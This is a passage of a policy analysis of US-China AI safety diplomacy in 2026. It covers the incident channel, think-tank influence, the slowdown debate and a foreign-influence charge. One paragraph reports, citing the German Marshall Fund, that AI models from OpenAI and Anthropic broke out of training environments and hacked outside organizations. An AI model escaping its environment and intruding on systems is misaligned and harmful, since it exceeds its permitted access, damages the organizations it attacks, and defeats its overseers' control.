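After Xi's visit to Washington the same week, the U.S. and Chinese governments each published their own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

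| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the term doesn't appear in China's English text. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name for the talks doesn't show that they are about machines far more capable than people, or that the two governments share a fear of such machines.

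Bessent said the United States had proposed the system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had recommended something similar in an article on 12 May, arguing that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also asked for incident reporting and early warning, though she said China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone.

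Both scholars wrote before the decision, and their advice fits it. But events that summer gave officials a more urgent reason for it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations in the same month, and similar incidents later involved Google's Gemini and China's Kimi K3. Such incidents would make officials want a quick way to tell a rival government that an intrusion was an accident.

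Carnegie is more likely to have influenced the agenda than the decision to talk. In July, Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, but the two would share some methods of testing for dangerous capabilities and learn what precautions the other was taking. He wanted them to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He would welcome binding agreements, but the proposal doesn't depend on them.

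Bessent's plans in November were similar. In a speech reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Singer and Sheehan had both recommended sharing best practices, but the same recommendation appears in many other policy papers. The Trump administration also had a nominally voluntary system for reviewing models before release, so its officials already had reason to discuss testing.

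In other respects, the governments did not follow the advice of Carnegie's analysts. Singer wanted narrow talks on extreme risks, but the governments agreed to discuss benefits as well. Singer and Sheehan opposed trading safety promises for looser chip controls, and Sheehan wrote that Washington should walk away if that was all Beijing wanted. Yet the American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to the state news agency's report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Looser chip controls were also among Xi's main requests that week. This doesn't show that anyone offered such a deal, but officials who had taken Carnegie's advice would probably have kept AI and trade further apart.

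### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

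The military agreement resembles a point that both Brookings and Tsinghua experts had affirmed by 2020, so their dialogue may have helped. But the description of the agreement comes from Bessent, and "involved" is weaker than "in control". Existing Pentagon policy on human judgment in the use of weapons could also have led to the same wording.

Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The news from Shenzhen was about the leaders' conversation, not a formal session of the dialogue.

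### The slowdown debate as a check on Carnegie

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He wrote that this would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

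China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run Global Times went further, quoting Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump also rejected a slowdown, writing that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president.

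In July, Sheehan prepared Carnegie's readers for what Chinese officials would say by writing that binding agreements with real teeth were "probably not possible right now". Beijing's reaction doesn't show how it would answer an offer without chip controls attached.

Two months after the dispute, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) gave a more debatable account in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* They acknowledged the "official pushback" but reported that Chinese technology and policy experts were responding with "skepticism" rather than "rejection", much as Americans were. The distinction is useful because officials defending a national position may be less flexible than their advisers.

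Some advisers, however, reject a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that other senior advisers there took the same position. They can't speak for every Chinese expert, and Gao still wanted rules that make AI trustworthy. But several engagement-oriented reports include his warning about human extinction, and Western readers who know only the warning will overestimate his support for a slowdown. His two statements are compatible, since someone can fear a disaster and think that slowing down is the wrong way to prevent it.

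### Concordia at OpenAI, and other readers outside government

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes Politico's report of the visit. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not answer requests for comment.

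The briefing is good evidence of access, but it came too late to explain why OpenAI favoured contact with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told Fortune on 11 September that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported similar views from another executive on 22 September.

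Concordia could still affect what OpenAI does next. Kwan Yee Ng said the American researchers were especially interested in whether China would consider slowing down if America did, and in how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia has good evidence on what scientists say about those risks, but much less on what companies do about them in private. It can offer only an informed guess about whether Beijing would slow down.

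Singer writes that Anthropic's Jack Clark thought Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks were similar to his own company's. Those results were probably from an evaluation report to which Concordia's staff had contributed. Clark's comment suggests that he knew the research and thought it credible, which is stronger evidence of influence than attending a briefing. It doesn't show that the research changed any decision at Anthropic, and Amodei continued to support chip controls.

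Journalists are the easiest readers to trace because they name their sources. Thompson drew on a dozen specialists for his article. The Jewish World Review column that repeated Concordia's count of safety papers also quoted Sheehan's warning that without information each government would "assume the worst" about the other. The columnist adopted Sheehan's remedy too, arguing for "mutual visibility" rather than trust. Such articles can make politicians and their voters readier to accept talks, but this influence is indirect and very hard to measure.

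### Sanders's panel and the charge of foreign influence

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a 75-minute panel at the US Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were Chinese experts, so the audience heard them directly instead of through a report. Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation. These details come from a hostile account, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026).

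BPI calls the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign" that also led to the bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop construction of new data centres. Sanders introduced that bill about a month before the panel, so the two Chinese speakers' appearance can't have caused it. BPI's wider charge has three other parts, and the evidence for them differs.

| Part of the charge | What BPI documents | What it infers |
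|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | Articles and videos critical of American data centres, published under the outlets' own names | That they helped turn Americans against data centres |
| Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai | Years of publications against chip controls; press investigations of his funding | That Chinese state interests lie behind the groups' work |
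| Foreign billionaires | Grants to American advocacy groups, some of which signed a letter demanding a moratorium | That the money produced the campaign and the bill |

BPI admits it can't say whether these three groups formally coordinate, and leaves the question to law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. Congressional committees have investigated Singham's network, but by May 2026 nobody had charged any of its organizations under the law on foreign agents. The donors in the third row are mainly Swiss, British and Danish. Their money may deserve more disclosure, but it isn't evidence of influence from Beijing.

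BPI's timing arguments are weak. It finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced his bill 107 days after more than 230 organizations signed the letter. But senators often take up the demands of large coalitions, and 107 days is not especially fast for a short bill. BPI also says that Xue criticized chip controls on Chinese state television "less than three months" before the panel, but the interview took place in February 2025, more than fourteen months before it.

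Xue is a counsellor of China's State Council, and both he and Zeng have appeared repeatedly in state media. A senator who invites them should tell the audience about these connections. Their media appearances fit BPI's view that they were following Beijing's script, but also the simpler explanation that state media interview well-known Chinese experts who hold acceptable opinions. BPI does not quote either man asking Americans to stop building data centres.

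The charge doesn't cover the organizations that explain Chinese AI safety to Western readers, since BPI doesn't name Concordia, Carnegie or Brookings. Sam Lyman, who wrote the BPI report and was previously Bessent's chief speechwriter, accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety. Bessent had announced plans for such talks that same month.

Beijing's behaviour in September also fits badly with a simple plan to make Americans slow down. The foreign ministry accused Americans of fearmongering, and state media told English-speaking readers that the whole debate was a cover for containing China. Officials with such a plan could have praised Amodei's call for restraint while objecting to the chip controls he favours.
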